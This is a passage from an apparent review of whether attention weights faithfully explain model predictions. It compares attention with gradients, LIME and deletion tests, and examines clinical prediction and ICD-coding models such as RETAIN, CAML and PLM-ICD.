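score = (*x* − *b*) × average gradient between *b* and *x*

With a baseline of 0, the average gradient is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the full change in the output. But the score depends on the baseline, and words have several possible baselines, such as a vector of zeros or the mask marker.

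Convenience is not a strong reason to prefer attention, because a basic gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass through the model. Leave-one-out scores are slower, because a 500-token note requires 501 runs.

Bastings and Filippova think none of these methods is a complete answer. Some give unreliable results, and a list of word scores cannot show how words combine. They also accept that attention may help users with other goals. Their argument is therefore stronger for a developer who wants to know which words mattered than for someone studying how information moves between tokens.

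### The mathematics of a one-layer model

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, work out exactly how attention and gradients differ in a small transformer. It has one layer with several heads and classifies a text from the [CLS] position. It has no residual connections, normalisation or feed-forward network. For one head, using the same matrices as before, the score for a class is

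*f* = Σ *a*ⱼ (*v*ⱼ · *w*)

Here *a*ⱼ is the attention weight from [CLS] to token *j*, *v*ⱼ is the token's value and *w* contains the output layer's parameters. The dot product *v*ⱼ · *w* is the value's effect on the class, and this effect can be positive or negative. An attention map shows only *a*ⱼ, or the average or largest weight across heads if there are several.

Changing a token's starting vector affects *f* in two ways, because the vector determines both the token's value and its key. For token *t*, the gradient is

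gradient = *a*ₜ × [*Cw* + ((*v*ₜ · *w* − *f*)/√*d*) *Bq*ᵀ]

The first term, *Cw*, is the effect of changing the value while the attention weights stay fixed. The second term, where *q* is the query of [CLS], is the effect of changing the weights through the token's key. If the token supports the class more than the weighted average does, giving it more weight raises the score.

Both terms are multiplied by *a*ₜ, so some correlation between attention and gradients is built into this model. This helps explain why Jain and Wallace found higher correlations without a recurrent network. They held the attention weights fixed, which removes the second term, but each word's gradient still contained its attention weight as a factor. In a BiLSTM, a word affects the output through many vectors with different weights, so its gradient no longer has its own attention weight as a factor.

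Lopardo and colleagues also analyse LIME, a method that removes random sets of words, runs the model on each shortened text and fits a simple formula in which every word has its own score. For long texts without repeated words, they show that a word's LIME score with one head is approximately

LIME score ≈ 1.5 × (*a*ₜ (*v*ₜ · *w*) − the same product for an unknown-word marker in its place)

Suppose a long radiology report contains these three words, the class is "effusion present" and the marker's product is 0:

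| Word | Attention weight | Effect of its value | Weight × effect | LIME score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | 0.02 | −4 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| effusion | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.075 |
| seen | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Effusion" gets the most attention weight and "no" gets the least. But LIME gives "no" the largest score and shows that it counts against the class. "Seen" also gets more attention weight than "no", even though the output layer completely cancels the effect of "seen".

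The case against using attention alone is very strong in this model, because the score is exactly the sum of the products of weight and effect, and an attention map shows only the weights. But the proof does not show that gradients or LIME are faithful in deeper models. The LIME result also depends on how the model treats the unknown-word marker.

Lopardo and colleagues also studied a six-layer transformer. For one negative film review, the correlation between LIME scores and average attention in the first layer was −0.42. It rose to 0.67 when they ignored the signs of the LIME scores. Attention therefore partly reflected which words were influential, but not the direction of their influence. This example covers only one review and the first layer, where each position still represents a single word.

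### From one attention layer to twelve

A transformer with pooling attention on top most closely matches the models in the early experiments, and a heat map of its pooling weights can be misleading for the same reason. The size of the problem may differ, however, because BERT's residual connections help each position keep information about its own word, and results from a BiLSTM do not show how far a given encoder has spread information across positions. Jain and Wallace's correlations and Serrano and Smith's 86–91% therefore do not transfer to BERT.

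When BERT classifies a text from its [CLS] vector, no single set of weights corresponds to pooling attention. Researchers have to choose among 144 heads or combine them, and the result depends on how they do it. The closest match is the weights that [CLS] gives in the last layer, but the residual connection also carries forward the [CLS] vector from layer 11, which may already contain the evidence for the prediction. Changing the last layer's weights might then have little effect on the prediction, even though attention in earlier layers was essential to it.

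Counterfactual weights are also harder to interpret in earlier layers. Changing the weights in layer 3 changes the vectors, and so the queries, keys and weights in the nine layers that follow. Bastings and Filippova describe a philosophical version of this objection, that attention cannot be a causal explanation because no one can change it while keeping everything else the same. This seems too strict, since the later changes are part of layer 3's effect, but the experiment then measures more than layer 3's direct contribution.

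Different attention weights can also give the same output in medical text encoders, because this follows from the algebra of a single head in a long text. Wiegreffe and Pinter's comparisons with equal weights and other random seeds can be adapted to any encoder. Hassid and colleagues ran a similar test on BERT, using averaged weights.

The importance of attention also depends on the task. Bastings and Filippova point out that random attention weights do little harm when classifying single texts, while equal weights substantially worsen machine translation. Most of the evidence in the dispute comes from classification, so attention may matter more than that evidence suggests in tasks that compare two texts, such as clinical inference.

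### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and unnatural inputs

Deletion tests work with any architecture, because they change the text instead of the weights. Comprehensiveness measures how much a prediction falls without the highlighted tokens, and sufficiency measures how much it falls when only those tokens remain:

comprehensiveness = *p*(full text) − *p*(text without the highlighted tokens)

sufficiency = *p*(full text) − *p*(highlighted tokens only)

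Here *p* is the probability of the class the model originally predicted. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good. For example, if a model gives pneumonia a probability of 0.90 for the full note, 0.35 without the highlighted tokens and 0.82 with only those tokens, comprehensiveness is 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.08.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can give conflicting results. Suppose a model gives pneumonia a probability of 0.90, and "consolidation" and "infiltrate" are each enough for it to predict pneumonia. If a map highlights only "consolidation", the probability might be 0.88 without that word and 0.85 with only that word. Sufficiency is then very good, at 0.05, but comprehensiveness is poor, at 0.02, because the map highlights only one of the two words the model used.

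Scores also depend on how much of the text a map highlights. A map that highlights the whole text has a sufficiency of 0 and usually high comprehensiveness, but it explains nothing. Researchers therefore need to keep the number of highlighted tokens the same when they compare methods.

A more serious problem is that deletion creates unnatural texts. A model trained on complete notes may never have received an input such as "fever consolidation left", and its predicted probability could fall because the text differs from its training data rather than because important evidence is missing. Bastings and Filippova raise this objection to both leave-one-out scores and deletion tests. Replacing words with a marker keeps the remaining words in place, but the fine-tuning data may not have included the marker either.

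Deletion can also produce natural text with a different meaning. Removing "no" from "no evidence of pneumonia" leaves "evidence of pneumonia". A large change in the prediction then shows that the model responds to the negation, but the new prediction is about a different claim.

Removing the same number of random words is a helpful comparison because it also makes the text unnatural. If removing the highlighted words causes a much larger fall, unfamiliarity alone is a less likely explanation. The comparison is imperfect because losing a verb may disrupt a sentence more than losing an adjective.

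Deleting a word from the input also removes more information than setting its attention weight to zero in the pooling layer, because the encoder has already passed information about the word to other positions before pooling. Deleting a word can therefore change the prediction a great deal even if setting its weight to zero has no effect.

### A learned explainer

Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, uses a small neural network called ExpNet that learns from attention weights which tokens people consider important. For each token, ExpNet receives 24 weights from the last layer of a fine-tuned BERT-base model. Each of the layer's 12 heads provides two, the weight from [CLS] to the token and the weight from the token to [CLS].

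Mihaila tested ExpNet on sentiment, grammatical errors and hate speech. Each time, ExpNet learned from two of the tasks and then marked important words in the third. People had marked the words in all the test texts, but a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced the training marks for sentiment and grammar. The scores are F1 for agreement with the human marks:

| Method | Sentiment | Grammar | Hate speech |
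|---|---|---|---|
| Random marking | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Average attention, last layer | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Attention rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
| Best of 12 existing methods | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

ExpNet had the highest F1 on all three tasks, but on grammar, marking tokens at random scored higher than every existing method. Those methods had to mark 15 tokens in each text, which may be nearly all of a short sentence. The low end of ExpNet's margin of error on this task (0.389 to 0.547) is also barely above the random score. Some gradient-based methods were slightly better than ExpNet at ranking words on grammar and hate speech, but not at choosing which ones to mark.

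These scores measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. If BERT classified a post as hate speech because of an irrelevant username, people would not mark the username, and ExpNet would learn to leave such words out of its explanations. Mihaila argues that agreement with people is a better standard where human understanding is essential, partly because of the problems with deletion tests. But a doctor checking whether a model uses the wrong evidence would be better off with no explanation than with a convincing one that hides the error.

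One of Mihaila's own results shows how much the two standards can differ. On hate speech, a version of ExpNet that received only the weights from each token to [CLS] scored 0.503, better than the full version. In the last layer, those weights affect only the tokens' own final vectors, while the classifier uses only the final vector of [CLS]. The weights therefore cannot have influenced the prediction, yet they were the best guide to the words that people marked.

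### Shifting attention in generative models

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, changed attention directly and measured the effect on four generative models. They wanted to know whether articles, prepositions and punctuation help a model to keep track of earlier text because they receive attention. In every head, they added a constant *δ* to the scores of these tokens before softmax:

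new weight = softmax(score + *δ*)

With the largest *δ*, 2, the average weight on these tokens at a distance of five rose by 16% to 24%. The models did not consistently improve:

| Model | Effect of the added attention |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No significant change |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | No significant change |
| OPT-1.3B | Better by up to 2.8 points at short distances, worse by up to 1.5 at long ones |
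| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Worse by up to 5.0 points, but from only two runs |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes a model's computation and does not control it. Their experiment is more direct than a correlation because they checked that attention had moved before measuring the effect. But the shift was small in absolute terms. In OPT-1.3B, for example, the average weight rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131. They also checked the shift only at a distance of five, although some of the most important null results were at distances of 40 to 90. They changed all heads in the same way, so helpful changes in some heads could have offset harmful ones in others.

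In another experiment, inserting commas near clause boundaries harmed predictions less than inserting random words. At a distance of 80 in GPT-2, the probability of the correct word fell by 0.007 with commas and 0.029 with random words. Dangal and Shakya suggest that punctuation helps because of the information in its vectors, not the amount of attention it receives. The comparison cannot separate the two, because attention also carries information into and out of those vectors. The random words also went into random positions, so position may explain part of the difference.

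Dangal and Shakya last tested whether models whose attention falls faster with distance are worse at retrieving facts. At a distance of 10, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-3.2-1B picked out the right fact about equally often (36.0% and 35.5% of trials). At 80, OPT did so in 84.0% of trials and LLaMA in 58.5%. Dangal and Shakya present this as evidence against a role for attention, but OPT's attention also fell less with distance, so the difference between the models is in the direction expected if attention did play a role. Their view is better supported by the fact that both models improved with distance while the models' average attention fell. Even this evidence is uncertain, because increasing the distance also changed the spacing between the competing facts.

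## Tests in clinical prediction and with doctors

Medical researchers were presenting attention weights as explanations in 2016, more than two years before *Attention is not Explanation* appeared. Many of their models take coded histories or hourly measurements as input instead of text, and most use pooling attention on a recurrent network. The results therefore do not transfer directly to transformer encoders, but they show what evidence clinical papers usually offer.

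### RETAIN

*RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) presents a model that predicts heart failure from the diagnoses, drugs and procedures recorded at a patient's earlier visits. The survey *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* (2021) calls it the best-known attention model for health records.

Its design avoids one problem with attention on top of a BiLSTM, where each vector already contains information from other words. In RETAIN, a visit's vector is just the sum of fixed vectors for the codes recorded that day. Two recurrent networks read the visits from latest to earliest, but only to compute weights. One gives visit *j* a single attention weight *α*ⱼ. The other gives it a list *β*ⱼ of numbers between −1 and 1, which rescale the entries of its vector. The contribution of code *k* at visit *j* is then

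contribution = *α*ⱼ × *w* · (*β*ⱼ ⊙ *e*ₖ)

Here *e*ₖ is the code's vector, *w* contains the output layer's parameters and ⊙ multiplies corresponding entries. Suppose each vector has one entry, *w* is 1, and a visit has an *α* of 0.5 and a *β* of 0.8. If the vector for heart valve disease is 2 and the vector for an anticoagulant is −1, their contributions are 0.8 and −0.4. Both codes share the visit's attention weight, but one raises the predicted risk and the other lowers it. Choi and colleagues say that *α* alone identifies an influential visit but not why it matters.

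RETAIN lost no accuracy through this design. Its AUC was 0.871, the same as an ordinary recurrent network's and well above the 0.790 of logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient with the outcome than to a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5.)

The evidence for interpretability came from one patient, who had skin problems for some time and then developed heart disease. The recent heart codes contributed a lot to the predicted risk, while the skin codes contributed little. When Choi and colleagues reversed the order of the visits, the predicted risk fell from 24.7% to 9.0%. Adding two heart drugs to the original record lowered it to 21.7%. The model therefore responds to order and medication, but these changes do not test whether the contributions are faithful.

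The drug experiment also shows a limit of the formula, which treats *α* and *β* as fixed even though both depend on the other codes in the record. Adding the drugs reduced the contributions of heart valve disease and irregular heartbeat at the last visit, although those codes had not changed. The contributions add up correctly for the record as it stands, but they do not show how the prediction would change if a code were missing.

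### From chosen patients to a survey of experts

Later papers often made stronger claims for attention on similar evidence. *An interpretable risk prediction model for healthcare with pattern attention* describes RETAIN as the first work that can interpret why a model makes particular predictions. *MGP-AttTCN* presents a model for predicting sepsis, names interpretability as its main advantage, and illustrates this with the weights for one randomly chosen patient. A random choice is better than a hand-picked one, but one patient cannot show how often the weights make sense. *Multitask Learning With Recurrent Neural Networks for Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome Prediction* gives more examples, with heat maps for 50 random patients out of 959.

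*On the Importance of Step-wise Embeddings for Heterogeneous Clinical Time-Series* (2023) describes attention weights that shift towards lung measurements as respiratory failure becomes more likely. It suggests that such patterns can help clinicians trust a model, but leaves a systematic comparison with medical knowledge to future work.

In *Hierarchical embedding attention for overall survival prediction in lung cancer*, Paolo, Greco and colleagues (2025) predicted survival from Italian clinical reports on 231 patients. They fine-tuned a medical BERT to recognise 25 types of clinical term, such as cancer stage, drug and symptom. Attention pooling then combined the terms' contextual vectors into sentence vectors, and those into one vector for each patient. The model put 64% of comparable pairs of patients in the right order of risk, compared with 56% when it averaged all the terms equally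 and 59% when it used features that experts had extracted by hand. Attention therefore improved the predictions, and the researchers examined in two ways whether its weights also explain them.

First, they trained the model again after shuffling the survival data among patients, which removed any real relationship for it to learn. The weights from the two models had an average cosine similarity of 0.58, and the researchers conclude that the weights depend on the true outcomes. A similarity of this size allows for large differences. For example, the weights (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) have a similarity of 0.54, although the largest weight is on a different item. But the test did not include a comparison between two models trained on the correct data with different random seeds. If those also had a similarity of 0.58, the shuffled outcomes would explain none of the difference.

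Second, four experts each looked at reports on four patients, with sentences coloured by attention weight, and rated their agreement from 0 (completely disagree) to 4 (completely agree). Paolo and colleagues report an overall agreement of 67.2%, which they call substantial. This matches 43 of the 64 available points. If that is how they calculated it, the average answer was 2.7, between "neutral" and "agree", and experts who were neutral about everything would have scored 50%. The experts thought that some scan findings and the diagnosis deserved more weight. The researchers reply that nearly all the patients had the same diagnosis, so it could not help the model to tell them apart. This defence is reasonable, and it shows why experts' agreement measures plausibility, because a sentence may matter medically without helping to rank these patients.

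### Attention over hospital notes

Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, repeated the main tests from *Attention is not Explanation* on hospital notes. Three of their five tasks used MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from Boston, to predict readmission within 30 days, death within a year, and which of 25 conditions a patient had. The other two predicted complications after hip and knee surgery at another Boston hospital. The main model was a BiLSTM with pooling attention.

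They also tried replacing the learned attention weights with weights from logistic regression, which gives each word one coefficient for the whole dataset:

weight of token = softmax(|coefficient of its word|)

A word that strongly lowers the risk gets as much weight as one that strongly raises it. The scores also ignore context, so "pneumonia" has the same score in "severe pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". The table gives the AUC for each model:

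| Task | Logistic regression | BiLSTM, no attention | BiLSTM, learned attention | BiLSTM trained with regression weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Death within a year | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Knee surgery complications | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Hip surgery complications | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 25 conditions | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

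Attention greatly improved the BiLSTM, but only to the level of logistic regression, whose coefficients a doctor can inspect directly. The fixed attention weights from the regression worked about as well as learned ones. They even worked fairly well when they replaced a BiLSTM's own attention weights after training. This replacement lowered the AUC from 0.71 to 0.69 for readmission and from 0.86 to 0.81 for the 25 conditions, the largest drop.

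The two sets of weights often differed considerably, but in a note about a patient with a brain tumour, switching to regression weights changed the predicted probability only from 0.798 to 0.800. Good predictions on these tasks therefore do not require the particular weights that the model learned, though they may still require weights that favour predictive words, as the regression weights do. The result is weaker on the area under the precision–recall curve, a measure that concentrates on patients who have the outcome. For death within a year, learned attention scored 0.47 and regression weights 0.42.

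The learned attention weights agreed only modestly with gradient-based scores. Kendall's *τ* averaged between 0.24 and 0.49, depending on the task and outcome, which means the two rankings put 62% to 75% of word pairs in the same order. The correlation was statistically significant for every note, but long notes have so many words that even a weak correlation can be significant. In a simpler model that processes each word separately, *τ* was higher, between 0.55 and 0.89.

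Jain and colleagues also shuffled the weights and searched for very different ones that gave the same prediction. In most cases, the prediction hardly changed, even in the simpler model. They conclude that attention weights do not, in general, meaningfully explain predictions from clinical notes. The objections to the original tests apply to these tests too, since they changed the weights without retraining the rest of the model. The comparison with regression weights partly addresses those objections, because Jain and colleagues trained one version of the BiLSTM with the replacement weights from the start.

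### Training the same model again

Retraining a model on the same data with a different seed would probably leave its accuracy about the same, and a doctor who relied on its heat maps would want those to stay the same too. Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *When Attention Fails*, trained 1,000 versions of an attention-based LSTM on clinical time series, changing only the random starting point. The models predicted death or sorted patients into severity groups. For the same patient, different versions gave large weights to different combinations of measurement and time. Yadav and Subbian conclude that attention is unreliable as an explanation for clinical decisions.

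*On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) found that attention weights were similarly unstable in text classifiers. It compared up to 100 seeds for recurrent and convolutional networks, including some trained on hospital notes about diabetes. Averaging each network's parameters over the course of training made the attention weights more consistent.

Instability can have two causes. Two versions of a model might both give a patient an 80% risk of death, while one puts most of its attention on blood pressure and the other on kidney function. The versions may use different evidence, since a very ill patient often has several abnormal results and each could be enough for the prediction. Both heat maps could then be faithful. Alternatively, both versions may use the same evidence but pass it through the network differently, in which case at least one map is misleading. To distinguish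 these cases, researchers would have to remove each measurement from the input of both models and compare the effects. If the effects matched but the attention weights did not, the second explanation would be correct.

In either case, one model's heat map is poor evidence about the disease. A researcher who found the highest attention weights on kidney function could not conclude that it is the best predictor of death, because another training run might put the highest weights on something else.

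Stable weights are not necessarily faithful either, as Kim, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Limitations of Deep Learning Attention Mechanisms in Clinical Research*, show with Korean survey data. They predicted diabetes from 127 variables and compared the attention weights from ten training runs on overlapping parts of the data. Some models had one set of weights and others combined 20. In two versions, the model estimated a mean and a variance for the attention values, to allow for uncertainty. Concentration in the table is the sum of the squared weights, which is 1 if one variable has all the weight and 0.008 if all 127 have the same:

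| Model | AUC | Correlation between runs | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of weights | 0.948 | 0.01 | 0.236 |
| 20 sets | 0.968 | 0.10 | 0.048 |
| One set, with uncertainty | 0.965 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 20 sets, with uncertainty | 0.976 | 0.66 | 0.01 |

Allowing for uncertainty made the weights much more consistent, but it also spread them almost evenly over the variables. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the extra term in the training loss, which pushes the weights towards small values. The consistency therefore comes at least partly from the training method and is little evidence of which variables matter.

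The researchers had deliberately included fasting blood sugar, which doctors use to diagnose diabetes. It was not among the six variables with the largest average weights in any of the four models, although how much a person walks was among them in all four. The way the researchers prepared the data makes it harder to interpret this result as a failure of attention. They scaled measured values to lie between 0 and 1 and entered missing values as 99,999. The model multiplies each value by its weight, so a missing value with a weight of 0.001 contributes about 100, while a measured value can contribute at most 1. They also did not remove blood sugar to see whether the predictions changed.

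These experiments used recurrent, convolutional or simpler networks. The equivalent test for a clinical transformer would be to fine-tune one encoder many times and compare the attention weights on the same notes. The runs would all start from the same pretrained parameters, so researchers could reasonably compare each head with itself across runs. With separately pretrained encoders, they would first have to match the heads, because the fifth head in one model need not have the same function as the fifth head in another. Clark and colleagues found that a second, separately pretrained BERT also gave [SEP] large weights, but an average over many texts can be stable even if the weights on the words of a particular note vary.

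### Explanations of clinical transformers

Several studies have tested explanations of transformers that predict clinical outcomes, but mostly with scores other than raw attention weights. Naylor, French and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff*, predicted death in hospital with BigBird, a relative of BERT for long texts, and with simpler models. They scored explanations in two ways. Infidelity measures how badly an explanation predicts the change in the output when noise is added to the input. Sensitivity measures how much the explanation changes when a few words are replaced by similar ones. Lower is better for both:

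| Model and explanation | AUC | Infidelity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, exact contributions | 0.811 | 0.0019 | 1.8 |
| Logistic regression, SHAP | 0.811 | 0.0018 | 0.4 |
| BigBird, integrated gradients | 0.836 | 0.034 | 21.5 |
| BigBird, simple gradient | 0.836 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

SHAP estimates a word's average contribution over many combinations of present and absent words. The scores suggest that explanations of BigBird are much worse than those of logistic regression, though BigBird is slightly more accurate. But the scores also rank SHAP above the exact contributions in logistic regression, which are correct by definition, so a low score on these measures does not guarantee a faithful explanation. The size of the gap between the two models is also uncertain, because the tests add noise to word frequencies for logistic regression and to token vectors for BigBird.

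Naylor and colleagues displayed some attention weights for a short passage but did not score them. They found it unclear whether the weights were of much practical use for understanding a classifier. A display of every weight among 1,000 tokens was also hard to read.

*XAI for Better Exploitation of Text in Medical Decision Support* (Ravichandran, Grune and colleagues, 2024) used two scores that take more of the encoder into account than attention weights do: Kobayashi and colleagues' vector lengths and ALTI. The model predicted death in intensive care from notes encoded by a version of ClinicalBERT. Masking the 15 highest-scoring tokens lowered its AUC from 0.80 to 0.73, while masking 15 random tokens left it at 0.80. This is good evidence that the scores identify words that matter to the model's performance, although some of the difference may be because random tokens include many words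 like "the".

The same scores matched human judgement poorly. A final-year medical student marked the relevant text for 200 patients, and F1 for the overlap was between 0.08 and 0.17. Part of the disagreement arose because the student often marked a condition only once, while the scores highlighted every mention. The student also marked "no melena" (melena is black stools, which can be a sign of bleeding), but the scores highlighted only "melena". Ravichandran and colleagues suggest that the model misses negations. Alternatively, the model may use "no" without the scores showing it, since ALTI can give a score of 0 to a token that mainly opposes the others. Masking "no" in these notes and measuring the change in predicted risk would help distinguish these explanations.

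More favourable evidence for methods that use attention comes from coded diagnoses and laboratory results. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, compared six explanation methods on three prediction tasks. They combined the two deletion measures into one score:

score = comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency)

The method of Chefer and colleagues, which combines attention with gradients, did best. Across six combinations of task and attention-based model, it beat random highlighting every time, integrated gradients four times, and every other method at least five times. It was also about 15 times faster than integrated gradients. Its weakest result was for a transformer that predicted length of stay correctly only 24% of the time. Fan and colleagues attribute this result to the model's poor training.

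They conclude that attention can explain predictions faithfully "when leveraged properly". This qualification matters because they did not test raw attention weights. Their results support using attention as one part of an explanation, but not displaying the weights as a heat map. They also caution that the findings may not apply to clinical notes.

### Medical experts' ratings of highlighted text

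A faithful explanation could still be of no use to a doctor. Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, asked five medical experts to classify research abstracts by type of study, such as systematic review or randomised trial. Each expert labelled 200 abstracts on a screen that showed the label predicted by XLNet, a transformer related to BERT, and the model's probability for that label. In most conditions, the screen also marked words according to their attention weight, using background colour, text brightness or the length of a bar under each word.

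After each abstract, the experts rated how helpful the highlighted words and the probability had been, from 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings of the highlights where the paper reports a significant difference between displays:

| Type of article | Background colour | Text brightness | Bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic review | 2.58 | – | 1.75 |
| Broad synthesis of evidence | 2.32 | 2.12 | 1.57 |
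| Randomised trial | – | 2.34 | 1.62 |
| Non-randomised trial | 2.09 | 2.03 | 1.63 |

The experts' average rating for the predicted probability was above 4 for every type of article. They preferred colour and brightness to bars, although people can compare lengths more precisely than shades. The same weights can therefore seem more or less helpful depending on how the software displays them.

Workload ratings were mixed. On a 100-point scale, average mental demand was 37 with background colour and 46 without highlights, but frustration was slightly higher with colour (30 against 28). With only five participants and standard deviations of 16 to 27 points, these differences could easily be due to chance. The 1,000 helpfulness ratings have the same weakness, because they come from only five people and so are not independent.

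The highlights came from the last layer of XLNet, averaged over its heads. At that depth, a position can contain information from many other words, and averaging can hide a head that picks out a useful phrase. The low ratings are therefore evidence against this kind of heat map, but they can't show whether another method would have been more helpful, because Carvallo and colleagues did not ask the experts to rate rollout, gradient-based scores or random highlighting. Highlights may also have had little to add, since XLNet's average F1 was 0.97 and an expert who simply accepted its label would usually have been right.

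Reviewers of a model for rehabilitation nursing were a little more positive. According to *Multimodal spatiotemporal graph convolutional attention network for dynamic risk stratification*, they gave its attention maps moderate scores for clinical relevance and usefulness in guiding action. The maps often highlighted sensible features but sometimes emphasised others for no clear medical reason.

Such ratings do not measure whether doctors make better decisions. Measuring this would require comparing doctors who see only a prediction with doctors who also see highlights, and reporting the cases in which the model is wrong separately. Suppose a model is right for 90% of patients. Without highlights, doctors accept 95% of its correct predictions and 60% of its wrong ones. With highlights, they accept 98% of the correct predictions and 80% of the wrong ones. If rejecting a prediction always leads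 to the opposite decision, the share of correct decisions rises from 89.5% to 90.2%, but doctors catch only half as many of the model's errors. A convincing but unfaithful heat map could have this effect.

Evidence from patient care is also missing in anesthesiology. Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, report that no prospective trial has compared outcomes around surgery between AI with explanations and AI alone.

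### Attention in recent clinical reviews

In the same anaesthesiology review, published in August 2026, Wang and colleagues warn that attention weights are not importance scores and that clinical papers often confuse the two. If a model gives a large weight to one moment in a recording of brain activity, an anaesthetist cannot infer that this moment caused the predicted depth of anaesthesia. The review cites *Attention is not Explanation* in support.

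They then credit attention with "genuine interpretability" for measurements over time. Their main example is a model that associated fast brain waves with light anaesthesia and gave more weight to slow waves when it predicted deep anaesthesia, which matches known physiology. This match is a useful check, because weights that contradicted physiology would be a warning sign. But it is only evidence of plausibility, and the problem they had just described remains. They are more careful about heat maps of medical images, where they say that highlighting sensible anatomy does not guarantee faithfulness, and the same caution applies to brain waves.

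In a February 2026 review, *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology*, Yang and Liu say that the reliability of attention weights as explanations is debated, but still recommend "RETAIN-like models with clear attention maps" for following cancer treatment over time. RETAIN suits this better than most attention models because its contribution scores take the codes' vectors into account and can be negative. A map of only its visit weights would lose both advantages.

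Yang and Liu also criticise studies that only present a visualisation or assess whether an explanation looks plausible. They propose testing whether explanations reflect the model's computation, whether they remain stable when the data change, and whether they change doctors' decisions as intended. For a model of cancer recurrence, they suggest giving doctors randomised case descriptions with and without explanations and recording their treatment recommendations and confidence. Such a trial would measure much more than a helpfulness rating does if it included cases where the model is wrong. Without those cases, greater confidence would look like a benefit even if the explanations made doctors less likely to notice an error.

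## Medical coding: attention compared with evidence marked by coders

After a patient leaves hospital, a medical coder reads the discharge summary and assigns codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which hospitals use for billing and statistics. The older version, ICD-9, has about 14,000 codes. The US version of ICD-10 has about 69,000 for diagnoses and 82,000 for procedures. Software can suggest codes, but a coder must find the text that supports each suggestion before accepting it.

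Medical coding is an unusually good test of attention heat maps because an ICD code needs support in the record, and coders know how to point to it. When a model predicts death in hospital, doctors may disagree about which words should matter. For coding, researchers can compare the words a model highlights with the words that professional coders marked for the same code. This comparison measures plausibility, and faithfulness needs separate tests.

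### A set of weights for each code

The best-known early model with label attention is CAML, which Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, trained on discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, the Boston intensive-care database. The summaries average about 1,500 tokens and 16 codes. A convolutional network first produces a vector *h*ⱼ for each position, which covers a window of ten words. The model then makes three calculations for each code:

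*a*ⱼ = softmax(*u* · *h*ⱼ)

*c* = Σ *a*ⱼ*h*ⱼ

*p* = sigmoid(*β* · *c* + *b*)

Here *a*ⱼ is the attention weight on position *j*, *c* is the summary of the text for this code, and *p* is the code's probability. Every code has its own learned *u*, *β* and *b*, but all codes share the vectors *h*ⱼ.

A heat map shows the effect of *u* but not of *β*, so a highlighted position can be evidence against the code, as in Lopardo and colleagues' one-layer model. Softmax also makes the weights add up to 1 for every code, including the thousands that the model rejects.

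PLM-ICD, which Huang, Tsai and Chen introduced in 2022, replaces the convolutional network with a transformer encoder pretrained on medical text. Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, write its attention step as

*a*ⱼ = softmax(*u* · tanh(*Wh*ⱼ))

where *W* is a learned matrix and tanh squeezes each number to between −1 and 1. The model then computes the summary and the probability as CAML does. The important difference is in *h*ⱼ. In CAML, a highlighted position can contain information only from words close by. In PLM-ICD it holds a contextual vector, so the information may come from much further away.

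Label attention helped CAML predict codes. Its F1 was 0.54, compared with 0.42 for a convolutional network that used one summary for all codes. With only the 50 most common codes, however, CAML did slightly worse than that network (0.61 against 0.63).

### One physician's ratings

Mullenbach and colleagues also asked a physician to judge explanations for 100 predicted codes. Four methods each chose the most important four-word phrase in the summary, and the physician read it with five words of context on either side, without knowing which method had chosen it. The table gives the number of phrases the physician selected:

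| Method | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| CAML's attention | 46 | 22 |
| Similarity to the code's official title | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| Convolutional network without attention | 36 | 13 |

The paper concludes that attention finds meaningful explanations, and for many codes it did. But choosing the phrase most similar to the code's title worked about as well, and because that method does not use CAML, it would choose the same phrase whatever CAML had relied on. A physician's approval is therefore very weak evidence that an explanation is faithful.

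Title matching had one advantage, because Mullenbach and colleagues left out cases in which no phrase resembled the code's title (about 12% of the pairs of summaries and codes in the test set). It still made some obvious mistakes. For "systolic heart failure", it chose a phrase saying that systolic pressure in the pulmonary artery was normal. CAML chose a phrase about a leaking heart valve, and the physician selected only the phrase from logistic regression, which mentioned "systolic dysfunction". With one physician and 100 codes, the small differences between the top methods could easily be due to chance.

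### The MDACE dataset

Asking a physician to rate every new method is slow, and the ratings are hard to compare across studies. Cheng, Jafari and colleagues (2023) released *MDACE*, the first public dataset in which professional coders marked the evidence for ICD codes. It covers 302 hospital stays from MIMIC-III. For inpatient billing, the coders marked 3,934 phrases averaging 2.2 tokens, 87% of them in discharge summaries.

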